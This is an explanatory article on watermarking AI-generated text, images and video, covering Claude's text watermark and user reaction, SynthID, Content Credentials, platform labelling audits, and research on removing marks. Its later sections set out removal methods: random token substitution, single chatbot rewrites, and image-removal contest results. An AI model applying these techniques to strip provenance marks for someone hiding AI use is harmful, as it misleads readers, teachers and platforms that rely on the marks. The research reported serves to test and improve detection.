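The worldwide rollout puzzled some people. Raschka pointed out that the watermark requires no retraining, so Anthropic could presumably switch it on for EU users alone. The United Nations University article *Provenance, Not Proof* called worldwide marking a choice rather than a legal obligation and suggested that running one system was probably cheaper. Anthropic says that it doesn't yet have a "durable way" to limit the mark by region. That may be true in the sense that text written in New York can easily end up in Paris, but OpenAI launched a regional default two months later, so a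 rough limit was evidently possible.

Anthropic first explained the method on 14 August, in an article that begins "Future Claude models will generate text that contains a watermark." The first watermarked models named in press reports are Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Bergmann (2026) wrote on 14 September, in the IBM article *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here’s what you need to know*, that both already carried the watermark.

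By early December Anthropic listed 19 marked models, including Opus 3, one of its oldest. For six of them (Opus 3, 4.5 and 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Haiku 4.5) the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes any of three settings:

- **Temperature** controls how often the model picks less likely words.
- **Top-k** limits the choice to a fixed number of the most likely tokens.
- **Top-p** limits it to the most likely tokens that together reach a chosen probability.

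Lowering any of these settings leaves the model with less choice, which weakens every watermark of this kind. This can't fully explain Anthropic's warning, which also covers raising the settings and doesn't apply to its newer models. Someone who wanted unmarked text from Claude might try an older model with unusual settings, but the older models are weaker.

### Cancellations and a removal tool

In the week of the announcement, dozens of people posted on X that they had cancelled their Claude subscriptions because of the watermark, according to *Anthropic水印计划引发争议 Claude用户取消订阅、考虑中国模型* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网's account of a Business Insider story. Business Insider interviewed four of them, and some supplied confirmation that they had cancelled. One was Arturo Villarroya, who works in public policy and had a plan costing at least $100 a month. He feared that the watermark would stay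 in his own writing even when Claude had only translated or spell-checked it. Others didn't want clients to find signs of AI in their work, including programming projects.

Anthropic told Business Insider that it had seen no rise in cancellations since the announcement. Outsiders can't verify this claim, which covers only a few days. But the evidence of a rise is a few dozen posts, and Anthropic had 300,000 business customers a year earlier. Nothing published so far suggests losses as large as those OpenAI feared based on its 2023 survey of ChatGPT users.

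Other people looked for a way to keep using Claude without the mark. In *Anthropic's AI watermark already has removal tools*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that US searches for "AI watermark remover" rose by 60% in a week. The figure doesn't show how many people were searching, and some of them may have wanted to remove visible logos from AI images.

The most popular tool came from Guillaume Meyer, an entrepreneur in Paris, who released it within days of the announcement. He said the first version took about five hours to build. By 19 August it had more than 14,000 stars, or bookmarks, on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The tool strips hidden characters and metadata from a text and then rewrites it. Claude's watermark doesn't use hidden characters, so only the rewriting could affect it.

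Meyer doesn't promise that the tool works, and its 14,000 stars show only that programmers were interested in it. Nobody outside Anthropic could have tested it on Claude's mark at the time. On 11 August, Southern (2026) noted in *Anthropic To Mark Claude Text & Files Under EU AI Act Code* that the company had not published a detector, and three days later Anthropic was still promising one "soon". The nearest evidence comes from Nemecek and colleagues' small test of Google's published version of SynthID-Text, in which paraphrasing defeated the detector. Thorough rewriting therefore plausibly works on Claude's text too.

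There was probably no marked text to test it on either. Stanciuc and the Chinese report both say marking began on 2 August, but only models launched from that date had to carry a mark, and Anthropic was still writing about "future" models on 14 August. So the people who cancelled that week were reacting to the announcement, and can't have noticed any change in Claude's writing.

Bergmann contrasts this with the "essentially zero controversy" over Gemini, which now has a billion users and has had the same kind of watermark since 2024. IBM has signed the EU code and will have to mark its own models' text, so it has an interest in calming people down. The comparison still suggests that people don't notice the mark when they read marked text. It doesn't show that Gemini's users accept the mark, since many of them may never have heard of it.

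### Whether the mark makes writing worse

The blogger John Gruber objected to the watermark as a matter of craft. *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (Gruber, 2026) argues that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing. "He leaped at the chance" is close to "He jumped at the opportunity", but a careful writer would have a reason to prefer one of them. Gruber accepts that a model has to trade quality against speed and cost, because users benefit from all three. But he wouldn't give up any quality for a watermark, because it serves somebody other than the user.

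According to Anthropic's explanation, Claude's watermark, like Aaronson's, changes only the source of the random number that settles a choice such as "leaped" or "jumped", without changing the odds of either word. Gruber, writing a day later, instead describes the method as a slightly crooked coin, with the model a little more likely to choose words from a secret "green" list than from a "red" one. That description fits some other watermarks, including the one in Puccetti's example, which do change how often a model uses each word.

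Gruber's complaint applies just as much to Claude without a watermark. If a model should always write its best word, it shouldn't pick words at random. A user who could make it always write its best word would get unmarked text, because there would be no choice between words for the watermark to affect.

The evidence so far supports Anthropic's claim about quality. The company says its internal tests found no effect on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's text, though it gives no figures. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a watermark from Meta that builds on Aaronson's scheme. In 6,000 side-by-side comparisons in five languages, people saw no difference in quality between marked and unmarked text, and the model's accuracy on 12 benchmarks held up. Companies that wanted to use the watermarks ran all these tests, but the results are consistent with each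 other and with the mathematics.

Gruber's criticism of how Anthropic communicated is stronger. Anthropic's first help page was called "How Claude marks AI-generated content" but didn't explain the method. Anthropic promised only that the mark was imperceptible and didn't change the text's meaning or quality. This left Gruber to guess that it used hidden characters and UNU that it used a green list. By the time Anthropic described the real method, people had already begun cancelling their subscriptions.

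### Fewer different answers

Watermarks of this kind use a fixed key that favours the same words each time, as Aaronson's scheme does. People notice this drawback only when they compare several answers to the same prompt.

In Raschka's example, applying *p*(1 + *g* − *G*) for all three rounds raises the probability of "gray" from 50% to 82%. Two answers to the prompt would use the same word at this point about 37% of the time without a watermark and about 69% of the time with this key. Another key might have favoured "overcast", so the watermark does not inherently favour "gray", but a company normally keeps one key. Someone who asks Claude for twenty café names may get less variety than before.

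Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that SynthID-Text, Google's method, makes answers to the same prompt more alike. The method switches the watermark off whenever a four-token sequence repeats within an answer, which stops the text from falling into loops. It could also track sequences from earlier answers, which would restore some variety but leave more of the text unmarked.

Meta's TextSeal restores variety by switching at random between two keys as it writes. The detector can't determine which key produced which word, so it has to average the scores from both. This weakens the evidence by a factor of √2, so the detector needs about twice as much text to reach the same confidence. Its successor, *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026), avoids this loss by merging the keys into one and adding a controlled amount of fresh randomness.

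Mistral, a French AI company, published its own solution in *Keyrings and TextOrca* on 2 December 2026. For the Keyrings watermark, the company prepares several sets of keys and secretly picks one set for each request, so two people who ask the same question will usually get answers marked with different keys. The detector, TextOrca, has to allow for every set that might have produced a text, which gives unmarked text more chances to match one by accident. With 16 sets, a simple way to keep the overall false positive rate at 0.1% would be to limit the rate for each set to about 0.006%, which would raise the threshold from about 3.1 to about 3.8 standard deviations.

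Mistral measured the loss of variety with Self-BLEU, a score for how many words and phrases answers to the same prompt share. It allowed each watermarked model's score to rise by at most 3.3 points over that of the same model without a watermark. At a matched loss of variety, the two versions of Keyrings detected 91% to 95% of watermarked answers of 256 tokens, or about 190 words, with a target false positive rate of 0.1%. They did better than SynthID-Text, textGrain and TextSeal2. Mistral found no significant difference in quality.

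Mistral was testing its own method, and so was Meta in a similar comparison in October. The table gives Meta's results for 200-token answers, with every method set to the same level of variety and a 0.1% false positive rate.

| Method | Detected in ordinary generation | Detected when a smaller model drafts the text |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text (Google) | 89% | 50% |
| TextSeal (Meta) | 81% | 71% |
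| textGrain (OpenAI) | 89% | 67% |
| TextSeal2 (Meta) | 91% | 89% |

Meta's new method and Mistral's each came first in their own developer's test, and OpenAI had already reported that textGrain matched or beat everything else it tried. The rankings are therefore weak evidence of which method is best. In ordinary generation, the gap between Meta's new method and those of Google and OpenAI is within the margin of error. More importantly, the companies' tests agree that a developer can hide a mark that a detector finds in about nine out of ten short, unedited answers, with only a small loss of variety.

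The last column of the table concerns speed. To save time, many AI services let a small model draft several tokens, which the large model then accepts or replaces. In Meta's experiments, the replacements made up about a third of the text, and with older watermarking methods they either had no watermark or had one made with a different key. OpenAI's way of combining textGrain with drafting raised the detection rate to 84%, but the large model accepted fewer drafts, and each round produced 5% fewer tokens.

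Google offers the same choice with SynthID-Text, which has one version that preserves speed and another that preserves the watermark's strength. Anthropic says its watermark has a negligible effect on speed. If Claude relies on drafting and Anthropic chose the faster version, Anthropic's detector may miss many more short answers than Google's original tests suggest.

### Authorship as all or nothing

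Meyer says he supports labelling where content comes from but opposes this technique because it "treats authorship as a binary thing". A text that Claude wrote and one it only helped to edit can carry the same mark.

Anthropic's help page partly supports him, and Axios gave the example of a press office that uses Claude to tidy up a release somebody else wrote. The article of 14 August was more reassuring. The watermark affects only the words Claude chooses, so if Claude corrects only grammar and punctuation, there may be too few of those words for the detector to find anything.

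The arithmetic of Aaronson's scheme, which is simpler than the tournament's, gives a rough idea of how much harder it is to detect proofreading than translation. Suppose Claude proofreads a 600-token essay and makes 20 corrections, each an even choice between two words. The detector's score rises by about 10, but chance alone moves it by about 24 in either direction, so about a third of unmarked essays would score at least as high. If Claude translates the essay and a fifth of the words are even choices, the score rises by about 60, which only about one unmarked essay in a hundred would reach.

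The signal is therefore a matter of degree, and it becomes binary only when somebody sets a threshold and treats every text above it as AI-written. It measures how many of the words Claude chose, which is a poor guide to who did the thinking. If a researcher writes a paper in Spanish and has Claude translate it, the translation carries the full mark, but a student can ask Claude for an argument and write it up in different words without leaving any mark. Anthropic concedes that a mark can't distinguish "Claude wrote this" from "Claude heavily edited this", so Villarroya was right to worry about translations, though probably not about spelling.

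Programmers have less reason to worry, because most of the mark in a program will be in the comments, and Anthropic expects the effect on the code itself to be negligible. The head of the AI firm Writer worried on LinkedIn that the watermark treats everything Claude writes as Anthropic's property, but Anthropic says the mark has no bearing on who owns a text.

### Who can check for the mark

Some users called the watermark a scarlet letter, meaning a public mark of shame. Bergmann replies that nobody can see the watermark without Anthropic's detector. That will reassure people who are worried about ordinary readers, but schools and universities can apply to use the detector, and they are the organisations most likely to punish people for using AI.

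Access to the detector has been narrower than the first reports suggested. The Chinese report from August says that Anthropic planned a free service that would let users and third parties check text themselves. *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026), published on 20 November, reports that most people still had no way to do so. In early December the detector was in a "private preview", open to approved organisations and to some businesses that need it to comply with the law. Anthropic plans to widen access but has given no date. It does run a free public checker for the signed metadata that Claude attaches to files.

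Because access to the detector is restricted, a university may be able to test a student's essay when the student can't. A student who used Claude only for proofreading can't check beforehand whether the essay will be flagged, or rerun the test to dispute the result. Restricting access makes the watermark harder to remove, but a university that relies on the detector ought to let an accused student see the score, the threshold and the false positive rate.

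Mistral made different choices when it launched its marks in December. Mistral's *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency* announces a detection API and a public verification page. But Mistral marks output by default only in its own app, Vibe, and API customers have to opt in. The public can check Mistral's text more easily than Claude's, but less of it will be marked.

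TextSeal2 allows a compromise between open and restricted detectors. Its watermark combines two keys, and the developer can publish one and keep the other secret. Anyone could then run a weaker test, which would need longer passages to reach the same confidence, while the developer kept the full test for disputed cases. People could still use the public key to forge that part of the watermark or to check whether they had removed it, but the developer could use the secret key to expose the tampering.

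## Marks on AI images and video

Even a small picture has about a million pixels that can hold a watermark, while a short text may give a model too few choices of words to hold one. A picture also has room for a logo, and people usually share it as a file that can carry a record of its origin. Companies that make image and video generators often combine several of these marks. Viewers benefit only if the marks reach them, which depends largely on the platforms where people post the files.

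### Three marks on one picture

An image made with Google's Gemini can carry a visible Gemini logo, a Content Credentials record in the file, and Google's SynthID watermark in the pixels.

Anyone can see the logo without special software, but it covers only a small part of the picture, so cropping or retouching removes it.

Content Credentials depend on a hash, a number that a fixed formula calculates from the contents of a file. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. The system works in four steps:

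1. Google's software writes a record of how the picture came about, for example that a generative AI tool made it.
2. It calculates the picture's hash and adds that to the record.
3. It signs the record with a private key that only Google holds.
4. A program that later checks the file recalculates the hash, compares it with the one in the record, and uses Google's public certificate to check the signature.

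If somebody pastes a crocodile into the flood, the hashes no longer match and the program reports that the file has changed. Writing the new hash into the record doesn't hide the edit, because the signature check then fails. An honest editor can use software that supports the standard and adds another signed record referring to the first.

The signature exposes changes to the record, but it can't stop the record from getting lost. A screenshot, for example, creates a new file without the record, and that file looks like any photograph that never had one.

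SynthID avoids this problem by changing the picture itself. A simplified watermark shows why tiny changes are enough. Suppose software follows a secret pattern to make half of a million pixels brighter and the other half darker, by 1 on a scale from 0 to 255, which nobody would notice. A detector that knows the pattern adds up the brightness of each half and subtracts the second sum from the first. In an unmarked picture, the two sums roughly cancel out. If pixel brightness typically varies by 50 around its average, chance moves the difference by about 50 × √1,000,000 = 50,000. The watermark moves it by 1,000,000, or 20 standard deviations. If someone crops the picture to a quarter of its size, the watermark still moves the difference by 10 standard deviations.

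But this detector needs each pixel's original position, and cropping or resizing shifts the pixels out of line with the pattern. As *SynthID-Image* explains, SynthID instead uses an encoder, which adds the watermark to a finished picture, and a trained decoder, which looks for it. Developers usually train the two networks together, cropping, compressing or resizing the watermarked pictures before they reach the decoder. The decoder learns to find the watermark in these damaged copies, while the encoder learns to keep its changes too small to see.

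SynthID marks audio by changing its frequencies. Because the encoder works on finished content, other companies can add SynthID without retraining their models.

| What happens to the picture | Visible logo | Content Credentials | SynthID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone forwards the original file | Stays | Valid | Detectable |
| Someone crops out the logo | Gone | Lost or invalid | Usually detectable |
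| Someone takes a full screenshot | Stays | Lost | Usually detectable |
| A platform strips the metadata | Stays | Lost | Usually detectable |

### Sora's disappearing logo

OpenAI released the video model Sora 2 and its app on 30 September 2025. In *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), the company promised a visible mark on every video at launch and Content Credentials in every file. The mark was a small cloud with cartoon eyes.

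Within about a week, half a dozen websites were offering to remove the Sora 2 watermark. 404 Media tested three of them for *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web*, and each removed the logo cleanly in seconds. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, called this predictable, because similar services had appeared within hours of earlier releases. One AI-generated clip of a woman proposing to a stranger on the subway got almost 5 million likes on TikTok without a visible mark.

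Subscribers to the $200-a-month "Pro" plan could download some videos without the logo, so they didn't need a removal service for those. The version of Sora for software developers added neither the logo nor Content Credentials, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025).

Even in the app, the signed record was unreliable. *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly*, a user's account of testing Sora downloads, found no record in videos with the visible logo but did find one in Pro videos without the logo. If that was OpenAI's general practice, each file had only one of the two promised marks. The Washington Post did find a record in the clip it generated, so the practice may have varied between accounts or changed over time. In January 2026, a journalist for The Decoder's article *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* saved a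 Sora video in two ordinary ways, and only one copy kept its record.

The article's headline figure comes from a test by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. ChatGPT failed to recognise most of the videos from Sora, OpenAI's own video generator. xAI's Grok called one authentic and attributed it to "Sora News", a programme that doesn't exist. OpenAI had never claimed that ChatGPT could recognise Sora videos, and its detector for Sora's invisible marks was a separate, internal tool. But a viewer who asks ChatGPT whether a video is real may not know that, and NewsGuard found that chatbots' answers rarely mentioned this limitation.

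Farid and Rachel Tobac, who runs a security company, still thought OpenAI should mark its videos. Tobac called a watermark "the bare minimum" because it would at least identify clips from less persistent users. Both expected determined users to get around it, and Farid said another company would eventually release a model with no safeguards.

Sora closed too soon to show whether better marks would have helped. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported in March that the service was using a lot of scarce computing power and that its research team would focus on simulating the physical world for robotics. The app and website closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* set 24 September as the closing date for the developers' version. None of this suggests that the marks played a part in the decision to close Sora.

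However, the videos still circulate. A mark in the video itself can outlast the service and OpenAI's logs, as long as someone keeps the detector running.

### What the platforms did with the record

In October 2025, The Washington Post tested what happens to Content Credentials after someone posts a video. Its reporters generated a clip with Sora, confirmed that its credentials named OpenAI as the issuer and generative AI as the source, and then posted it to eight major social platforms with the default settings.

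All eight platforms removed the record or gave users no way to see it. Only YouTube showed viewers any notice, and they had to click into the video's description to find it. The notice read "Altered or synthetic content" and didn't mention AI.

Several of the companies that were failing to use Content Credentials had helped to run the system. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, sit on the steering committee of the coalition behind it. TikTok and LinkedIn had said in 2024 that they would use the standard to label AI video.

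A larger test the same month also found that most AI content got no label. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169, or 33%. Pinterest did best, labelling 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool but none from other companies' tools, and Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators.

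Indicator repeated the audit in 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports these results:

| Platform | Share of AI posts labelled |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | about 50% |
| TikTok | about 33% |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. Google was also adding Content Credentials to its own output more consistently. But whether a post got a label still depended on the tool that made the file, the device used to upload it and the platform.

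Viewers see a label only if every step in this chain works. If a generator attaches a record to 90% of its images, 80% of those records survive until upload, and the platform displays a label for 80% of the records it receives, viewers see a label on 58% of the images (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8). About two in five images arrive unlabelled, even though each step succeeds at least 80% of the time.

A platform that strips the record can still inform its viewers if it reads the record first and displays its own label. An Adobe executive who helps lead the Content Credentials project told Indicator that many platforms read the records but sometimes use them only internally. Stripping does more damage when people download the file and post it elsewhere, because the next platform has no record to read.

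The obstacles seem to be mostly commercial. Brendan Quinn, who heads the news standards body IPTC, told Indicator that the platforms had the talent to adopt Content Credentials "tomorrow" and lacked only the will. Meta's image tools apparently didn't attach Content Credentials at the time of the second audit, although adding metadata is easy compared with building an image generator. A platform gains little from telling people that a popular video is fake, and may lose some of the attention the video would have brought.

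### Google's optional logo

On 14 August 2026 Google let people turn off the visible mark on images, videos and songs they make with Gemini or Flow, its filmmaking tool, but kept the invisible marks. Android Authority's *Google now lets you remove the watermark from Gemini's creations* (2026) reports that Josh Woodward, the executive in charge of Gemini, had asked users about their biggest complaints, and that removing the logo was among the ten most popular requests.

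Woodward announced the change as "Papercut fixed", using "papercut" to mean a small annoyance. He described it as a balance between creative control and safety, according to TechRadar's *Gemini now lets you turn off the visible watermark* (2026). The option isn't available in countries such as China, where the law requires a visible mark. ChatGPT already produced images without a visible mark, so Gemini users who disliked the logo had an obvious alternative.

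There are decent reasons for the change. A shopkeeper who makes a poster with Gemini isn't deceiving anybody and may not want Google's logo on it. The logo also did little to stop fraud, since anyone could crop it out or use a removal service, as with Sora. SynthID is much harder to remove by accident and should still be detectable after ordinary edits.

But the people making the pictures asked for the change, and it leaves viewers worse off. If a joker posts the picture of the flooded high street to a neighbourhood group, everyone there can see from a logo that it is AI-generated. Without the logo, somebody has to become suspicious, save the picture and run a check, and by then other people may have forwarded it. People don't doubt a convincing fake, so they won't check it for an invisible mark.

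Google's figures show that people rarely check for its marks. The company had marked more than 100 billion images and videos by 19 May 2026 and more than 180 billion by 7 October, an average of about 570 million a day between those dates. By October it was handling a little over a million checks a day, or about one for every 570 new items. Checks by individuals can't replace a mark that everyone sees, although most marked pictures mislead nobody and need no check, and one check by a journalist may benefit thousands of readers.

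Platforms could replace the visible Gemini logo by checking every upload for SynthID and displaying a label. This would work even if the original metadata were missing and no viewer was suspicious. Since May, Google has offered selected businesses a detection service to build into their own systems, and Google's *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited* suggests using it to label synthetic media. OpenAI opened its checks to developers in July. If most large platforms used these services, viewers might have little need for the logo. But judging by the two audits, Google made the logo optional well before platforms were ready to replace it.

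The harm depends on how many people use the setting to remove the logo, and Google hasn't published that number. The logo stays unless someone switches it off, but that is so easy that some people who would never have bothered with a removal service will do it.

### What a public check can tell a viewer

Google first offered its SynthID Detector to a limited group of journalists, media professionals and researchers in May 2025. That November it let anyone check an image by uploading it to the Gemini app (Kohli and Richardson, 2025, *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*). Google later extended the checks to video and audio, and made them available in Google Search and the Chrome browser.

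Gemini and OpenAI's checker each recognised SynthID only in content from their own company's tools, so either could miss a SynthID mark in a picture made with the other's. On 7 October 2026 Google opened the SynthID Detector to everyone. It covers content from both companies, the chipmaker Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao. Google promised to add Apple soon, according to Constantin (2026), in *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*.

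Viewers need a Google, Apple or OpenAI account to use Google's SynthID Detector. Google confirmed to Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, that there was no other way to get access. The detector deletes an uploaded file after giving its result but keeps a digital fingerprint of it for 24 hours. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that daily limits apply and that Google's terms forbid bulk checks by software. These limits make it harder to remove the mark by trial and error, but also harder for outsiders to measure the detector's accuracy.

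A positive result means that an AI tool from one of the four companies probably made or edited the file, but it doesn't show whether the tool made the file or only edited it. If someone uses Gemini to remove a lamp post from a real photograph of a flood, the result can be the same as for an AI-generated image of a flood that never happened. For video and sound, the detector shows which parts carry the mark, and this helps to identify an AI scene inserted into real footage.

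As with text, a negative result proves little. The EBU, the association of European public broadcasters, reports that people have built tools they say can remove SynthID.

Google doesn't publish error rates for the public detector. In its engineers' October 2025 tests, a version of SynthID for outside partners caught 99.72% of marked images even under the most damaging edits they tried, with a false positive rate of 0.1%. The next best method caught 83.37%. If the public detector also had a 0.1% false positive rate, it would wrongly flag about 1,000 of every million unmarked files. That would be a small risk for someone checking one suspicious picture, but a platform checking billions of uploads would want a stricter threshold.

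The only outside evidence here is a very small test. NewsGuard removed the visible logo from five images made by Google's generator, and Gemini identified all five as AI-generated. It did much worse on Sora videos, which had no Google watermark. Kohli and Richardson explain that Gemini combines the SynthID check with its own reasoning about an image. Users should therefore check whether an answer comes from a detected mark or from the chatbot's judgement, since NewsGuard's results suggest that the chatbot's judgement is far less reliable.

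Meta's Content Seal shows the risk of relying on a company's description of its own watermark. In July 2026, Meta launched the image generator Muse Image with this invisible mark, which it said would survive cropping, compression, resizing and screenshots. It also released a preview of a public checker, which recognised all 40 Muse images that Reuters reporters tested. When the reporters cropped images to a half or a third of their original size, the checker missed more than half (Yildirim, 2026, *Meta's AI Detector Can't Detect Images It Generated Itself, Report Finds*). Clubic's *Meta a créé un outil pour détecter les images générées par IA* (2026) says it still recognised 45%.

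The test can't show whether the crop destroyed the mark or the preview checker was set too cautiously to report it. Either way, users got the wrong impression after an edit that Meta had said the mark would survive. This failure matters even when nobody is trying to deceive, because people crop pictures all the time.

### Which companies mark their output

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit organisation concerned with the dangers of AI, compared what seven developers were doing.

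| Company | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | SynthID | SynthID |
| OpenAI | Research prototype only | Content Credentials |
| Meta | None found | Invisible marks, with restricted detection |
| Anthropic | None found | Made no images |
| DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI | None found | None found |

Smaller companies were also a problem. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and found that 38% had adequate watermarking and 8% had adequate labelling of deepfakes. People who wanted an unmarked picture could choose from many generators instead of removing a watermark.

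In May 2026, OpenAI began adding Google's SynthID watermark to images from ChatGPT, Codex and its API, alongside the Content Credentials it had used since 2024. On 31 July it extended SynthID to supported audio and added audio files to its public checker. Using a rival's watermark saved OpenAI from developing its own and made it possible for a single detector to check both companies' output.

Nvidia was Google's first SynthID partner, using it for videos from its Cosmos models in 2025. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, also listed Apple, Kakao and the voice-generation company ElevenLabs as partners. The public detector covered four companies when it opened in October, but ElevenLabs wasn't one of them, so the public can't necessarily check a partner's output.

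Google is also working on ways to prove that a photograph is real. Its Pixel 10 phone attaches Content Credentials to pictures as it takes them, and Google announced in May that it would extend this to video on its recent phones. Meta plans to label such photographs on Instagram. Content Credentials could help the owner of a real flood photograph answer people who dismiss it as AI, as long as the credentials survive.

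## Tests of removing and forging watermarks

In Google's own tests, SynthID's watermark remained detectable more than 99% of the time after the most damaging edits on the company's list. But someone who wants to remove a watermark can keep trying edits that aren't on that list until one works. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* that, under two assumptions, such a person can remove any watermark without making the content worse.

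### The impossibility theorem

Zhang and colleagues call a watermark strong if nobody with realistic computing power can remove it without clearly lowering the quality of the content. A weak watermark only has to survive a stated set of changes, such as copying and pasting or light editing. The theorem rules out strong watermarks if the remover can do two things:

1. **Judge quality.** The remover can tell whether a changed version answers the prompt at least as well as the original.
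2. **Make small random changes.** A reasonable share of these changes must preserve quality, and a long series of them must be able to lead from any good answer to any other.

Someone removing a watermark doesn't have to preserve the text's meaning. A student who wants a B, for example, can submit a different essay from the one the model wrote, as long as it would earn a B.

The remover makes a small change, keeps it only if the quality holds, and repeats. Which changes stay depends on quality and chance, not on the secret key. After enough changes, the result is effectively a random pick from all the good answers to the prompt, and it would have been just as likely if the company had used another key. The detector therefore flags it about as often as it flags unmarked text, which is its false positive rate.

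Random token replacements gradually remove the mark left by the simple scheme that favours a secret half of the vocabulary. A marked passage with 72 favoured tokens out of 100 scores 4.4 standard deviations above chance. Someone who replaces tokens without the key will pick a favoured one only half the time. After 50 random replacements, the passage has about 36 of its original favoured tokens and 25 new ones, so it scores 2.2, well below a threshold of 4. After 100 replacements it scores about 0. The theorem extends this to marks hidden elsewhere, such as in the order of an essay's arguments, because the proof doesn't depend on where the mark is.

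Some prompts have only one good answer. An attacker can't change that answer without making it worse, but it had no watermark to remove, because adding one also requires a choice between good answers.

The theorem doesn't establish how long removal takes. The number of attempts grows with the number of changes needed before the text no longer depends on the original, which for a long essay could be a few hundred or too many to be feasible. If only one attempted change in four preserves quality, the remover needs about four attempts for each successful change.

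Zhang and colleagues tried the procedure on 200-token news passages with three text watermarks. The average detection scores fell from 6.2, 8.2 and 3.5 standard deviations to 1.6, 1.5 and 0.7, all below the threshold of even a detector with a 5% false positive rate. GPT-4 slightly preferred the originals, by less than 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. The researchers expect better AI to help removers more than defenders, because judging quality will get easier.

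### How well the assumptions hold

Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, tested both assumptions on longer pieces, such as 500-word news articles, using three watermarks and seven ways of altering the text. They allowed up to 1,000 single-word changes or 100 rewrites of the whole text. The altered texts were still far from a random pick, since language models correctly identified which of two starting texts an altered version came from in all 4,555 checks.

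Automatic judges of quality also made many mistakes. The best one scored 77% on a standard accuracy measure when compared with human opinions, and small losses of quality that a judge misses at each step can ruin a text over 100 steps. On average, the procedure removed the mark from 26% of texts. Human reviewers thought only about 40% of the successes they read were as good as the originals, which lowers the estimated success rate to about 10%. One of the slower methods took 213 seconds per rewrite, or almost six hours for 100 rewrites.

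These results show that the theorem's procedure was impractical in 2025, but they are weaker evidence that watermarks are safe, because a mark can disappear long before a text loses all resemblance to the original. With one of the three watermarks, changing one sentence at a time removed the mark from 75% of texts, and an estimated 49% of texts lost the mark but kept their quality. The exact figures are uncertain because the reviewers were ten volunteers who read at most 20 texts for each combination.

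### Rewriting and translating text

Someone who wants to hide their use of AI is more likely to have another chatbot rewrite the text once. *MarkSec* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared this with four more specialised methods on six watermarks and three small open-weight models. The table shows the effect of a single rewrite on continuations of web pages, averaged over the three models. The detectors had a target false positive rate of 1%, and an AI judge decided whether the quality was acceptable.

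| Watermark | Detected before rewriting | Share of detected marks removed | Share of all texts that lost the mark and stayed acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGW, which favours words on a secret list | 96% | 79% | 69% |
| SIR, whose list depends on the meaning of the text so far | 72% | 81% | 55% |
| SynthID-Text | 97% | 89% | 82% |

These tests used an independent version of SynthID-Text, built from Google's published method, so the figures don't measure Google's or Anthropic's own detectors. The figures in the last column are probably too high, because AI judges often approved text that people thought was worse. But rewriting would still be a serious weakness even if the true figures were half as large.

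Removal rates can also make a method look better than it is. One specialised method removed 186 of 191 SynthID marks, but only 49 of the resulting texts were acceptable. Li and colleagues found that, for every watermark in the web-page test, plain rewriting gave the best balance between removing the mark and keeping the text acceptable, so the most useful method requires no technical skill.

A watermark is more likely to survive paraphrasing in a long text, such as a term paper, than in a single paragraph. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024) ran a standard paraphrasing program on watermarked texts that averaged more than 1,000 tokens. The program removed one leading watermark from at most 3% of them, because plenty of evidence survived in the phrases it left unchanged. ChatGPT removed the watermark from 16–20% of the texts.

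Repeated paraphrasing makes watermarks harder to detect. *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (2026) tested three watermarks that a model adds by following instructions. The chance that a marked text scored higher in detection than an unmarked one was at least 0.99 for unedited text and between 0.80 and 0.87 after three rounds of paraphrasing. Guessing would give 0.5.

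*VOW* (2026) warns that an AUC (area under the ROC curve) such as 0.85 doesn't guarantee useful detection at a low false positive rate. If the scores of marked and unmarked texts follow normal curves of the same width, a detector with that AUC catches only about one marked text in five at a 1% false positive rate. *VOW* limits its claims to relatively intact text after testing paraphrases by a current model, GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI's textGrain has a similar limit, since its detection rate fell to 17% when a quarter of the words changed.

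In the test of instruction-based watermarks, translating a text into French and back lowered the score by at most 0.065. *Vaporizer* (2026) likewise found translation less effective than other ways of removing SynthID's text mark. Translating a text back probably restores many of its original words, but an essay left in the new language has none of them, so a mark like Aaronson's disappears.

### Removing marks from images

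In 2024 the AI conference NeurIPS held a contest called "Erasing the Invisible", in which teams tried to remove watermarks from images. The contest had two tracks with 300 images each, and only teams on one track knew which kinds of watermark the organisers had used. The organisers measured how many images a detector still identified as watermarked, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and how much the image quality had declined.

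*First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues, 2025) reports that the detector still recognised 3.7% of the winning team's images on the first track and 4.3% on the second. Keeping the method secret therefore gave almost no protection. The team accepted a few extra detections in return for better-looking images. *Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (2025) reports that a team that came fifth among 65 participants on the first track removed one of the two marks from all 150 images that carried it.

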